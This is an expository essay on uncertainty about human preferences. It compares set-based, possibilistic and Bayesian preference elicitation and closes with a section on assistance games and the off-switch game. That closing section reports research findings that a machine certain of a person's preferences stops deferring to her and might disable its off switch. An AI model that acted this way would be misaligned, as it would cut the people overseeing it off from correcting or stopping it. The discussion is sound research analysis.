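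Suppose those bets show that she would think it 60% likely he had taken the drug if he recovered and 20% likely if he didn't. These must average to 50%, so she must think recovery in the trial is 75% likely, because 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. She therefore gives him a 60% chance of recovering on the placebo, and the same chance without the trial. The method still needs an assumption about what she cares about, but this one is easier to defend.

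The father may have a simpler way to separate his daughter's beliefs from her tastes if he has evidence about her beliefs that doesn't come from the choice. If he knows that she believes the forecast's 0.3 chance of rain, and that carrying the umbrella costs her 1 in any weather, her leaving it at home shows that x is at most 3.33.

### Keeping beliefs and tastes together

If the father doesn't know what she believes, he can infer from her choice only that p·x is at most 1. She might think rain 10% likely and lose 5 by getting wet, or think it 50% likely and lose 1. She can't both think it 50% likely and lose 5, because she would then have packed the umbrella. If he records separate ranges of 0.1 to 0.5 for p and 1 to 5 for x, he allows that combination. Packing could then be better by as much as 1.5, which contradicts his only observation, that she left the umbrella behind.

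Nau compares ways of representing uncertainty about both the world and preferences. One can use a set of probability distributions with one utility function, or a set of utility functions with one probability distribution, as the proposal recommends. One can also use a set of each and allow every combination, but Nau says this has no natural basis in axioms about preference. The more general method keeps a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function, and ranks two options only when every pair gives the same ranking.

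Other theorists have looked for conditions on preferences that separate indecision due only to tastes from indecision due only to beliefs. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, give axioms for the tastes-only case and show that a partial form of completeness characterises preferences that fall into either case.

Sets of pairs, each combining a probability with a utility, behave less simply than sets of probabilities or utilities alone. In an example that Nau analyses, with a museum visit added here as the prize, one pair combines a 10% chance of rain with a value of 0.1 for the visit, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The other combines a 30% chance of rain with a value of 0.4. Averaging the two pairs' expected utilities gives a 20% chance of rain, with the visit worth 0.325 if it rains and about 0.23 if it doesn't. The value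 of the visit therefore depends on the weather in the average, although it doesn't in either pair.

For this reason, dropping completeness from the standard axioms isn't enough to get a set containing only pairs. The resulting set must contain at least one pair, but it can also contain functions whose utilities depend on the state. Nau adds an axiom to control them.

The example also shows how evidence about a person's tastes can determine her beliefs. If she says that the museum visit is worth at least 0.11, she rules out the first pair and leaves only the second, so her probability of rain must be 30%. Someone who had recorded her beliefs and tastes separately would have missed this. But Nau warns against treating even these probabilities as a person's true beliefs, because they depend on the arbitrary decision to give the best and worst outcomes the same utilities in every state.

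### Uncertainty about one's own future tastes

People are often uncertain what they themselves will want. A woman choosing the menu for a dinner several months away may ask for both fish and steak, because she doesn't know which she will fancy. If she knew she would want fish, adding steak would be worth nothing to her. The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 that people who value flexibility in this way, and meet some mild conditions, choose menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes. The value of a menu is then

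V(menu) = the sum, over possible tastes s, of P(s) × (the utility under s of the best item on the menu).

Different lists of tastes can give the same ranking of menus. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) consider someone who chooses among menus drawn from three dishes and always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. She might have three possible tastes, each of which gives a different dish 2 points and the other two 1 point. Or each taste might give the dishes 2, 1 and 0 points, with the order rotating from one taste to the next. Her preference for longer menus follows from either list.

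Dekel and colleagues separate the two lists by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers the first dish or a coin toss between the other two, and the caterer adds a coin toss between the first dish and the second. This addition leaves the total unchanged under the first list but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second. They prove that choices among such menus identify the set of possible future tastes, provided that each taste obeys expected utility.

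Choices among these menus still don't identify the probabilities of the tastes. Suppose the woman is equally likely to want fish or steak. When she wants fish, she values it at 4 more than steak, and when she wants steak, she values it at 2 more than fish. She would choose the same menus if she were 80% likely to want fish and valued it at 2.5 more than steak, and 20% likely to want steak and valued it at 5 more than fish. This is the same rescaling as in the umbrella table.

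Dekel and colleagues suggest solving this with something whose value doesn't change with her tastes, such as money. If each unit in the example is worth £1, the caterer could offer her fish with the right to swap it for steak and £3. Under the first description, she would swap only if she wanted steak, for a gain of £5, so the right is worth £2.50. Under the second, she would always swap, gaining £0.50 if she wanted fish and £8 if she wanted steak, so the right is worth £2. The most she would pay for the right therefore shows which description fits her.

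News that changes the probabilities can also make it possible to identify them from choices. In an example from *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009), a retailer thinks that high demand has a probability of 2/3 if consumers are confident and 1/3 if they aren't. Multiplying the probability of high demand by 1.2 and that of low demand by 0.6 gives 0.8 and 0.2 when consumers are confident, which add up to 1. When they aren't, it gives 0.4 and 0.4, which don't. No such rescaling works in both cases, so the retailer's choices among contracts identify the probabilities. These choices wouldn't identify them if the news didn't affect demand. The method also assumes that the news doesn't change how much each level of demand matters to the retailer.

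The woman's uncertainty is about her preferences, but it has most of the features that are supposed to make probability suitable for uncertainty about the world. She will know by the evening of the dinner what she wants, and she can count how often she has chosen fish before. So the proposal would have her use an interval even though she may have good evidence for a probability.

### Imprecise beliefs and definite tastes

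Other researchers use imprecise methods for the world and a definite utility function for preferences, the opposite of what the proposal recommends. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study AIXI, an idealised AI agent that predicts its observations by combining a vast range of computable hypotheses. Some hypotheses stop making predictions, so the weights on what happens next can add up to less than 1. One can treat the missing weight as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter consider treating it as ignorance instead, which allows every probability distribution that gives each event at least its stated weight.

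They then calculate utility with a Choquet integral, which generalises the average to weights that don't add up in the usual way. Here it equals the lowest expected utility under any of the allowed distributions. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather, with 0.3 missing, and that getting wet has a utility of −3 and packing an umbrella has a utility of −1. The integral puts the missing weight on rain, so going without the umbrella scores 0.5 × −3 = −1.5, and packing it is better. If the two weights were rescaled to add up to 1, the chance of rain would be 2/7 and going without would score −0.86, which is better than packing it. Wyeth and Hutter find that the integral is easier to approximate by computer in some cases, but they acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

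A person can rank all outcomes completely and still give a gamble an interval of utility, as in the theory Denœux and Shenoy (2019) develop in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*. Their theory uses belief functions, which can assign weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. In their example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Red gets a weight of 1/3, and "black or yellow" gets 2/3 as a group.

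Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black explains both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. In the theory, a bet on black has a weight of 1/3 on losing and 2/3 on "win or lose, no idea which". Suppose someone finds "win or lose, no idea which" worth between a 20% and a 30% chance of winning, but can't be more exact. The bet on black is then worth between 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.13 and 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, less than the 0.33 for red. The bet on "red or yellow" is worth between 0.47 and 0.53, less than the 0.67 for "black or yellow".

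She has no doubt that she prefers $100 to nothing. But her interval has width partly because her attitude to ignorance about the urn is unsettled. If she could name an exact chance, say 25%, that was as good to her as complete ignorance, Denœux and Shenoy's theory would give the bet on black a single utility, even though she would know no more about the balls. It is hard to say whether this unsettled attitude counts as uncertainty about the world or about preferences.

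### Combining the methods in one calculation

An adviser may have good evidence about the weather but only a vague remark about what his client wants. He could reasonably use probability for the weather and a fuzzy set for the preferences, but the order of the calculation can change which choice ranks higher. Suppose the father rates each choice of clothing by the lower of two degrees, one for convenience and one for comfort. A thin jacket is convenient to degree 0.5, and comfortable to degree 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The chance of rain is 50%. If the adviser takes the lower degree in each kind of weather, he gets 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. If he averages comfort first, he gets 0.5, and the lower of the two degrees is then 0.5. A raincoat with a definite score of 0.4 is better than the jacket by the first calculation and worse by the second.

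Iwamoto, in *確率的ファジィ意志決定について* (*On Stochastic Fuzzy Decision-Making*), found an inconsistency of this kind in Bellman and Zadeh's method. Solving the problem one stage at a time gives the same answer as comparing every complete plan when the system is predictable, but not when it involves chance. Iwamoto and Fujita (1995), in *Stochastic Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, proposed a different stage-by-stage equation, which agrees with Bellman and Zadeh's result only for predictable systems.

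## Learning preferences from fallible answers: the methods compared

Few people could tell an adviser that flavour has a weight of 0.9 for them. The adviser usually has to work out the weights from simpler questions, such as whether they prefer ham or duck, and people sometimes answer these wrongly. The effect of a wrong answer on the advice depends on how the adviser records it.

### One answer, three methods

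Suppose the colleague's true weight on flavour is 0.9, which makes duck her favourite. She is reading an email when the man asks, and she says she prefers fish to duck.

If he uses a set of possible weights, he treats her answer as certain and permanently discards every weight above 2/3, including the true one. This changes the option with the smallest maximum regret from ham, at 3, to cheese, at 0.67.

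In the possibilistic method of Adam and Destercke, he attaches a confidence to each answer. If his confidence in this answer is 0.7, the weights above 2/3 have a possibility of 0.3. For each sandwich, he finds the largest regret over the weights up to 2/3 and the largest regret over all weights, then adds 0.7 times the first to 0.3 times the second. Cheese gets 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.97 and ham gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3, so he buys cheese. If his confidence were below 0.6, he would buy ham. A confidence of 1 gives the same result as the set, and a confidence of 0 means he ignores the answer.

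A Bayesian needs a starting distribution and a chance of error. Suppose the man thinks that all weights are equally likely, and that his colleague pays attention 70% of the time and otherwise answers at random. Half of her random answers will be right by luck, so she is right 85% of the time. The chance that she says "fish" is 0.85 × 2/3 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.617. By Bayes' rule, her answer raises the probability that her weight is at most 2/3 from 67% to (0.85 × 2/3)/0.617 = 92%. Her average weight falls from 0.5 to 0.37, and cheese beats ham by 7.5 to 7. With this starting distribution, he would buy cheese as long as he thought her answers were right more than half the time.

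| Sandwich | Largest regret, answer certain | Averaged largest regret, confidence 0.7 | Bayesian average utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.67 | 1.97 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Duck | 9 | 9 | 3.7 | 9 |
| Fish | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Ham | 2 | 2.3 | 7 | 7 |

All three methods now recommend cheese, the worst of the four for her. Allowing for error hasn't protected her from the first mistake, and it makes a difference only if he asks her another question.

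### The questions that follow

A common way to choose the next question is to ask the person to compare the current recommendation with the option that could beat it by the most. For the set of possible weights, those options are cheese and ham. She is paying attention this time and says ham, which puts her weight between 0.5 and 2/3. Ham is the best sandwich throughout that range, so its largest regret is 0 and the questions stop. This seems to guarantee that ham is the best choice, but when the man buys it, she loses 2 points.

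He could never have discovered the mistake this way, because the strategy only produces questions on which the remaining weights disagree. Whichever answer she gives, some weight fits all her answers.

With the possibilistic method, weights above 2/3 remain possible to some degree, and duck is the rival that could beat cheese by the most. She says she prefers duck to cheese, which holds for any weight above 0.64. Ham now has the lowest averaged regret and duck is again its strongest rival, so the man asks about those two. She says she prefers duck, which holds for any weight above 0.7. No weight fits all three answers. If he gives each answer a confidence of 0.7 and multiplies the degrees of possibility, the highest possibility for any weight is 0.3. Adam and Destercke define the degree of contradiction as 1 minus this value, which here is 0.7.

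A Bayesian can use the same three answers:

| Weight on flavour | Answers it fits | Possibility | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.64 | Fish over duck | 0.09 | 26% |
| 0.64 to 0.67 | Fish over duck, duck over cheese | 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.67 to 0.70 | Duck over cheese | 0.09 | 1% |
| 0.70 to 1 | Duck over cheese, duck over ham | 0.3 | 68% |

The second and fourth ranges each fit two answers and have the same possibility, but the fourth gets far more probability because it is more than ten times as wide. The Bayesian buys duck, which scores 7.02 to ham's 7. The man would buy fish if he went by averaged regret, which is 0.87 for fish, 0.90 for ham and 0.93 for duck. These margins are tiny, and the Bayesian's success depends on the uniform starting distribution, which is no better justified here than before.

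Sets can also allow for mistakes. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that keeps every utility function compatible with all but a limited number of the answers. If the man allows one mistake in three, he keeps the second and fourth ranges. Duck then has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.57. This method therefore finds her favourite without probabilities or degrees of confidence, but he has to decide how many mistakes to allow.

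Another option is to allow a margin, so that "fish over duck" means only that fish is at most a stated amount worse than duck. That works for close calls, but her slip was large. A margin of 1 point raises the limit on her weight from 2/3 to 5/6, and he would need a margin of 1.4 points to keep 0.9 within the limit.

In *Efficient Exact Computation of Setwise Minimax Regret for Interactive Preference Elicitation*, Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson (2021) look for the small group of options that minimises a person's maximum regret when she can pick her favourite from it. On this menu, the best pair is cheese and duck, because the better of the two is never more than 0.57 below her best sandwich. The same pair is also the best question to ask, judged by the maximum regret that remains after the less helpful answer. Whichever she prefers, the man can then buy a sandwich within 0.57 of her best,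 whereas asking about ham and duck could leave him with a maximum regret of 0.8. Like the simpler strategy, this calculation assumes that she answers correctly.

### What the guarantee is worth

Adam and Destercke's main argument for their method is that it keeps the strong guarantees of the set-based method, while Bayesian methods give guarantees only on average. This argument is good when every answer is right, because the averaged regret then never rises from one answer to the next and is never lower than the regret the set-based method would give for the same answers.

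They also say that the averaged regret is no longer an upper limit on the true regret once someone makes a mistake. After the first answer, cheese had an averaged regret of 1.97, but the colleague's true regret from buying it would have been 3.6. The 1.97 is an upper limit on the expected regret under every probability distribution that gives at least 70% to weights up to 2/3. This is still only a guarantee on average, though it holds for many distributions, while the Bayesian's holds for one. An adviser who expects mistakes therefore gains less over the Bayesian than the argument suggests.

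### Simulated people who make mistakes

In 2021, Adam and Destercke tested their method in 200 simulations. Each simulated person chose among 30 options with random scores from 0 to 1 on four criteria. She answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise. Questioning stopped after 15 answers, when the calculated regret reached 0, or when her answers contradicted each other. Contradictions sometimes appeared by the third question.

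| Confidence given to each answer | Mean true regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.032 to 0.055 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.030 to 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.063 to 0.100 |
| 1 (the set-based method) | 0.105 | 0.082 to 0.127 |

The possibilistic method more than halved the regret, and it did as well with a confidence of 0.5 as with the correct 0.7, which is reassuring for an adviser who has to guess the confidence. However, in another of the experiments, where every answer was right, lower confidence made the calculated regret fall more slowly, so an adviser who guessed too low would need more questions to be equally sure.

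The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the degrees of confidence. The possibilistic program stopped when it reached a contradiction, while the set-based one couldn't reach any and kept narrowing a set that might already have excluded the true weights. Stopping early may account for part of the difference. The set-based program also made no allowance for mistaken answers, although Bertsimas and O'Hair's method was already available. The tests included no Bayesian method, so they can't support the claim that possibility theory handles fallible answers better than probability does.

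All of these people were simulated, and their mistakes were independent and equally likely on every question. Real people probably make more mistakes when two options are close, and some of their mistakes are biased in one direction, as in the experiment on cleaning up a beach.

### Repairing contradictory answers

Stopping at the first contradiction loses the answers the person could still have given. In a later paper, *Identifying and repairing inconsistencies in preference elicitation* (2022), Adam and Destercke look for maximal coherent subsets, which are groups of answers that can all be true together, but where adding any other answer would create a contradiction. The colleague's three answers form two such groups. One contains duck over cheese and fish over duck, and the other contains duck over cheese and duck over ham. Finding all the groups is slow in general, because 20 answers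 have about a million subsets, so they use an approximation.

The groups can show what kind of error occurred. Someone who dislikes any serious fault might put a weight of 0.7 on the lower of a sandwich's two scores. An adviser who assumes fixed weights will think that flavour matters most to her when she compares sandwiches with poor flavour, and that price matters most when she compares expensive ones. Her answers fall into two separate groups of similar size, which suggests that the adviser's model is wrong. Random slips tend to produce several overlapping groups. In one example with three right answers and three wrong ones, Adam and Destercke found four groups of roughly equal size and could not tell which answers to remove.

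In *Handling Inconsistent Preferences using Possibilities and Information Fusion* (2023), Adam and Destercke report how far the recommended option fell short of the person's favourite under several methods. They discuss the repairs in more detail in *Handling inconsistency in (numerical) preferences using possibility theory* (2024).

| Method | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Set-based, no repair | 0.125 |
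| Possibilistic, no repair | 0.037 |
| Naive correction | 0.233 |
| Assume that a certain number of answers are right | 0.130 |
| Keep the coherent group with the most certain answers | 0.046 |
| Keep the best coherent group | 0.007 |

Nobody could use the last method in practice, because it requires knowing which group leads to the best recommendation, but it shows how much a perfect repair could achieve. Of the repairs an adviser could use, keeping the most certain group did best by a wide margin, but none of them beat the possibilistic method without repair. The comparison may be unfair to the repairs. According to Destercke, they used 20 answers collected in advance, whereas in his experiments on possibilistic questioning each question depended on earlier answers. These data were also simulated, and the comparison again included no Bayesian method.

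Contradictions can also reveal a wrong model. Adam and Destercke simulated people whose criteria could interact, so that good flavour might matter more in a cheap sandwich, and fitted a model without interactions. They detected a contradiction in 8% of cases after five answers, 30% after ten and 40% after 15. They think the interactions made little difference in the remaining cases. An adviser who uses sets may not get this warning, and can then rule out the person's true preferences even if every answer is correct. This happens in an example from *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, where an analyst fits ordinary expected utility to the choices of someone who distorts probabilities and treats losses differently from gains.

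Once an error is detected, it still has to be corrected. Adam and Destercke's poster about the same work reports that switching to a model with interactions after a contradiction reduced the average shortfall only from 0.095 to 0.068. They suspect that the new model had too many unknowns, since with four criteria the number rises from three to 14. When the right model had as many unknowns as the wrong one, switching cut the shortfall from 0.103 to 0.006. They still list distinguishing a person's mistakes from a wrong model as a difficult problem.

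The man at the sandwich shop could more simply tell his colleague that her answers conflict and ask which one she would take back. Destercke proposes programs that would do this. In his sketch, a program recommends one option over another, and the user finds that implausible. The program lists the two earlier statements behind its recommendation, she withdraws one, and the recommendation reverses. He describes this work as only just beginning.

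### Tests that include a Bayesian method

In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the comparison missing from Adam and Destercke's tests, though without a possibilistic method. They used eight real datasets of options scored on several criteria and simulated people's answers to between 20 and 80 questions, with up to 30% of the answers wrong. One competing method was a Bayesian program that starts from a uniform distribution. The other, stochastic ordinal regression, keeps only the utility functions that fit the answers and calculates the share that supports each preference. The scores below, averaged over the eight datasets, measure how strongly each method supported the person's true preferences between pairs of options. The maximum score is 1.

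| Share of answers that are wrong | Bayesian | Ordinal regression | Datasets on which the Bayesian method did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.923 | 0.928 | 1 of 8 |
| 10% | 0.914 | 0.912 | 8 of 8 |
| 20% | 0.903 | 0.890 | 8 of 8 |
| 30% | 0.888 | 0.863 | 8 of 8 |

Treating answers as certain works slightly better than allowing for mistakes when all the answers are correct, but increasingly worse as mistakes accumulate. On two datasets, ordinal regression did worse with 80 answers than with 60. Wang and colleagues explain that the extra answers included more wrong ones, which can rule out the true utility function.

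The Bayesian program's formula for mistakes may explain why it did slightly worse with perfect answers. It takes the chance that someone picks a over b to be

e^U(a) ÷ (e^U(a) + e^U(b)),

so mistakes are more likely when two options are close. But all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and even the widest possible gap gives a chance of only 73%. Someone with a flavour weight of 0.9 would choose fish over duck 47% of the time. A program that expects so many errors will learn slowly from a person who makes none.

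The experiment mainly compares two assumptions about error, so the table does not show that probability works better than sets. Counting the share of surviving utility functions gives each of them equal weight, as would a Bayesian who started with a uniform distribution and believed that people never err. The experiment's lesson, that an adviser should allow for mistakes, agrees with Adam and Destercke's results and applies to all three methods.

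Other researchers have built Bayesian methods for noisy answers, but their work does not settle the comparison. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, extend the approach to problems with too many combinations of choices to list, and report that it is practical. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* reports that a method based on minimax regret did better than others from the literature in tests with 50 simulated people who sometimes contradicted themselves. But it judged the methods by their worst-case regret and the worst-case rank of their recommendations, which are close to what minimax regret is designed to minimise, whereas a Bayesian would have judged them by their averages.

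### Tests with real people

Few of these studies involve real people. Toffano and colleagues cite one earlier study of regret-based recommendations with real users. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports a larger set of results with real people.

Its method first narrows the set of possible weights by choosing each question to split the remaining set near its centre. It then removes from a long list of candidate weights those that the answers rule out. In simulations with six criteria, this method needed fewer questions than minimax regret to estimate the weights equally well. A rival method based on binary search needed about as few, but noisy answers affected it more, and the new method's error was 30% smaller. The study didn't test a Bayesian or possibilistic method.

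The researchers then asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a national transplant policy, such as more years of life gained against fewer deaths on the waiting list. They needed about 40 questions on average, and one person needed 74. People who gave up did so after about eight questions. The researchers excluded them, so the 26 may be more patient than most.

Afterwards, each person answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% excluding cases that people had judged too close to call. Most of the failures were on close comparisons. The figure rises to 91.2% if predictions that miss by no more than 0.1 in utility count as correct. These near misses could come from small errors in the estimated weights or from people answering inconsistently. The study doesn't separate the two causes, though asking some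 questions twice could have done so.

It did check whether the assumption of fixed weights was to blame. Thirteen people had explained some of their answers in writing, and the researchers gave the answers and explanations to language models, which aren't limited to fixed weights. The best model predicted 79.2% of the later answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. So a weighted sum seems adequate for this task, although 13 people are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

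None of these studies compares all three methods on the same people. A useful comparison would give each method the same number of questions, let each allow for mistaken answers, and judge the recommendations by whether people still endorsed them a week later.

### Destercke's scorecard

In his talk on preference modelling, Destercke compares the methods by what they can express instead of by test results. He wants to be able to record that a statement about someone's preferences is certainly true or false, that he has no idea whether it is true, or that the evidence about it is contradictory. He also wants to record degrees of belief.

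| | Probability | Sets | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignorance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contradiction | No | Yes, but not how serious it is | Yes, with a degree |
| Degrees of belief | Yes | No | Yes |

Probability scores lower on representing ignorance because what a uniform distribution implies depends on how the analyst lists the hypotheses. Sets can represent a contradiction as an empty set, although minimax regret with the usual questions never produces one.

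Probability also lost a mark for hiding conflict between sources, but that judgment is more doubtful. To combine two probability distributions, a Bayesian multiplies them and rescales the product to add up to 1. Adam and Destercke object that the rescaling hides any conflict. Destercke adds that the product adds up to less than 1 even when the sources agree, so a low total before rescaling isn't a sign of conflict.

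A Bayesian can reply that the total is informative when the man compares it with what another hypothesis predicts. Under his model, the chance of getting his colleague's three answers was 0.048, which is the number he divides by when he rescales. If she had been answering at random, the chance would have been 1/8, or 0.125, about 2.6 times as high. So if he had thought it 5% likely that she was answering at random, he should now think it 12% likely. Statisticians call this comparison model checking, and it can expose a wrong model as well as careless answers. Wang and colleagues' program has no exact formula for the number, but it already maximises a lower bound on the number's logarithm, so getting a rough value takes almost no extra computation.

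The Bayesian check takes more work, since someone has to think of the rival hypothesis, whereas the possibilistic method detects a contradiction without one. But a contradiction isn't always worth flagging. A person who is wrong 15% of the time has a 91% chance of making at least one mistake in 15 answers, and many of those mistakes will conflict with something else she has said. The adviser needs to know whether there are more conflicts than such mistakes would produce. He can judge this from the degree of contradiction only if he knows how high it usually gets, and he would have to work that out from an assumed error rate, as the Bayesian does.

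Destercke concedes several limits of possibility theory. It can represent a statement as at least somewhat certain, or as less than fully possible, but not both. If the man learned that between 30% and 70% of people like his colleague prefer duck to ham, he couldn't record both figures. He also couldn't faithfully record the bare judgement that she is more likely to care about flavour than about price. Possibility theory doesn't include probability as a special case, so an adviser with good survey data would have to discard some of it. Its idea of contradiction, taken from logic, is also stricter than the one used for probabilities. More general theories, which use sets of probability distributions, avoid some of these limits but are harder to compute with.

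The scorecard also has no row for unsettled preferences. Destercke's procedure, like the others here, assumes that a single model describes the person. In his PhD thesis, "Learning Preferences under Severe Uncertainty", Loïc Adam (2024) says that someone who can't compare two options should give her answer a confidence of 0, which leaves the possibilities unchanged. If the man in his late mother's flat thought hard about ten pairs of her things and could rank none of them, a program would have the same record of him as of someone it had never asked.

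## AI systems that act on uncertain human preferences

An AI assistant planning a woman's trip might find a cheap, non-refundable flight. Her earlier answers suggest she would want it, but the assistant isn't sure. It can book now, ask her first, or drop the idea. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of choice as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act, propose the action and let the human stop it, or switch itself off. Researchers now call such models assistance games. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know the human's utility function.

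### When an uncertain machine should ask

Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let doing nothing be worth 0. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, asking is better than the machine's best alternative by the smaller of two amounts:

(average gain when U is positive) × (probability that U is positive)

(average loss when U is negative) × (probability that U is negative).

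Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the gain in expected utility from asking a person before acting is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book a flight for a woman, and the flight is worth +1 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Booking it without asking has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking her first has an expected utility of 0.6, because she stops the booking in the bad cases. An assistant that kept only the expected utility of 0.2 would book without asking.

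People also make mistakes. If she wrongly approves or wrongly vetoes with probability e, asking is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e. The assistant should ask only if e is below 0.4. In general, when the stakes are equal, it should ask if she is less likely to be wrong than its best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

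They also consider someone who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a machine whose uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking is then

σ² × (how fast her chance of approving rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess).

The first term is the benefit of her responding to U, the value of the action. The second term is the loss her interference would cause if it were unrelated to U, as a lightning strike on the machine would be.

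The assistant might have only the set of possible values for the flight, {+1, −1}, with no probabilities. Or it might use possibility theory, giving +1 a possibility of 1 and −1 a possibility of 0.4. The table applies the rules from earlier sections.

| Rule | Book | Ask | Drop the idea | Asks if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 − e | 0 | e is below 0.4 |
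| Largest regret, set | 1 | e | 1 | e is below 1 |
| Lowest utility (maximin), set | −1 | −e | 0 | never, unless e is 0 |
| Averaged regret, possibilities 1 and 0.4 | 0.4 | e | 1 | e is below 0.4 |

Given the same set of utility functions, minimax regret makes the assistant ask almost anyone, while maximin makes it drop the idea without asking. Levi's rule keeps only options that are best under some utility function. It excludes asking if the person being asked ever errs, because booking is best under one function and dropping the idea is best under the other. Whether a machine consults anyone therefore depends on the decision rule its designer chooses, as well as on the set of utility functions.

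Under minimax regret, the assistant would consult a woman who is wrong 90% of the time, although tossing a coin between booking and dropping the idea would cut the largest regret from 0.9 to 0.5. The result also depends on the stakes being equal. If a bad flight would lower her utility by 10 instead of 1, the largest regret from asking rises to 10e, and the assistant asks only if e is below 0.1. If it instead maximises expected utility with the original probabilities, the limit becomes 0.13. The answer therefore depends on how utilities are normalised, as averages over utility functions do.

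Making a machine less certain than its evidence warrants can make it more deferential but less useful. Suppose the evidence supports a 90% chance that the woman wants the flight, but the designer sets the figure at 60%. If she errs 20% of the time, the assistant asks her, which is worth 0.7 given the evidence, instead of booking, which is worth 0.8. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

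Later studies changed the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats it as a game in which chance picks the utility function. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational human in this game is unrealistic because she minimises her own utility. In their version, the person first reports some of her choices, and the machine learns from them before proposing a change to her plans. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never consulted the person. Three methods of calculating a probability distribution over utility functions, two of them approximate, led to broadly similar decisions. They conclude that an approximate distribution is better than none.

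Benavoli and colleagues also show that a machine's objective affects its proposals. Suppose the machine knows the woman's preferences exactly and she never errs. If it maximises her utility, it will suggest the best flight, but if it maximises the chance that she accepts, it may suggest any flight slightly better than the one she has. They call the second strategy "corporate" because it leads to more rounds of messages, which are profitable for companies that charge by use.

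*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies machines that know things the person doesn't. More communication never lowers the payoff that the machine and the person can expect to achieve together. But the best strategy can involve less deference with limited communication than with none, so designers can't assume that a machine that shares more information will also defer more.

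### Deference that fades

As the assistant learns what the woman wants, it has less reason to ask her. When it is 60% sure that she wants the flight, it asks her, provided she errs less than 40% of the time. When it is 99% sure, it asks her only if she errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine with no uncertainty about what a person wants has no reason to defer to that person if they might be wrong.

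This does no harm if the machine is right, but it is dangerous if the machine becomes certain of something false. If the woman hates one particular airport and none of the assistant's hypotheses includes airports, more data will raise the probability it assigns to whichever wrong hypothesis fits best. Its designers could reserve some probability for "none of these", but that hypothesis has no utility function, so they would have to decide separately what the machine should do if it were true. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

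Representing preferences as a set of utility functions changes how an assistant stops deferring to the user. Under minimax regret, the assistant keeps asking as long as the set contains a function under which the flight is bad, however unlikely that function seems. But if it treats answers as certain, one careless answer can remove that function from the set, and the assistant immediately stops asking.

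An unsettled preference, which Armstrong called a source of fuzziness, doesn't give an AI assistant a lasting reason to defer to a person. Her answer can't reveal a preference she doesn't have, so the assistant would need some other reason to let her decide.

### When people must choose between options they can't compare

Benavoli and colleagues' result about forced choices is directly relevant to deference. They consider someone who cares about two things and has a utility function for each, which she applies with perfect consistency. When she has to choose between options that the two functions rank differently, she weighs the functions against each other, using weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next.

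Suppose the woman cares about comfort and speed. A night train is 4 points better than a flight for comfort and 3 points worse for speed. On average she gives the two equal weight, which puts the train ahead by 0.5 points. If her weight on comfort varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses the train about 76% of the time. Now suppose a second train is 1 point better than the flight for comfort and equally fast. Its average lead is also 0.5, but she always chooses it, because no weighting favours the flight.

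Suppose a traveller chooses a flight over the night train 24% of the time. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will treat those choices as mistakes. If it assigns an 80% probability to her wanting the night train, it will book the train without asking, because it estimates her chance of being wrong at 24% and its own at 20%. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine with no uncertainty never defers to such a person, even though she hasn't made any mistakes. Developers usually collect the data for aligning language models by making people choose, so they risk misreading those choices in the same way.

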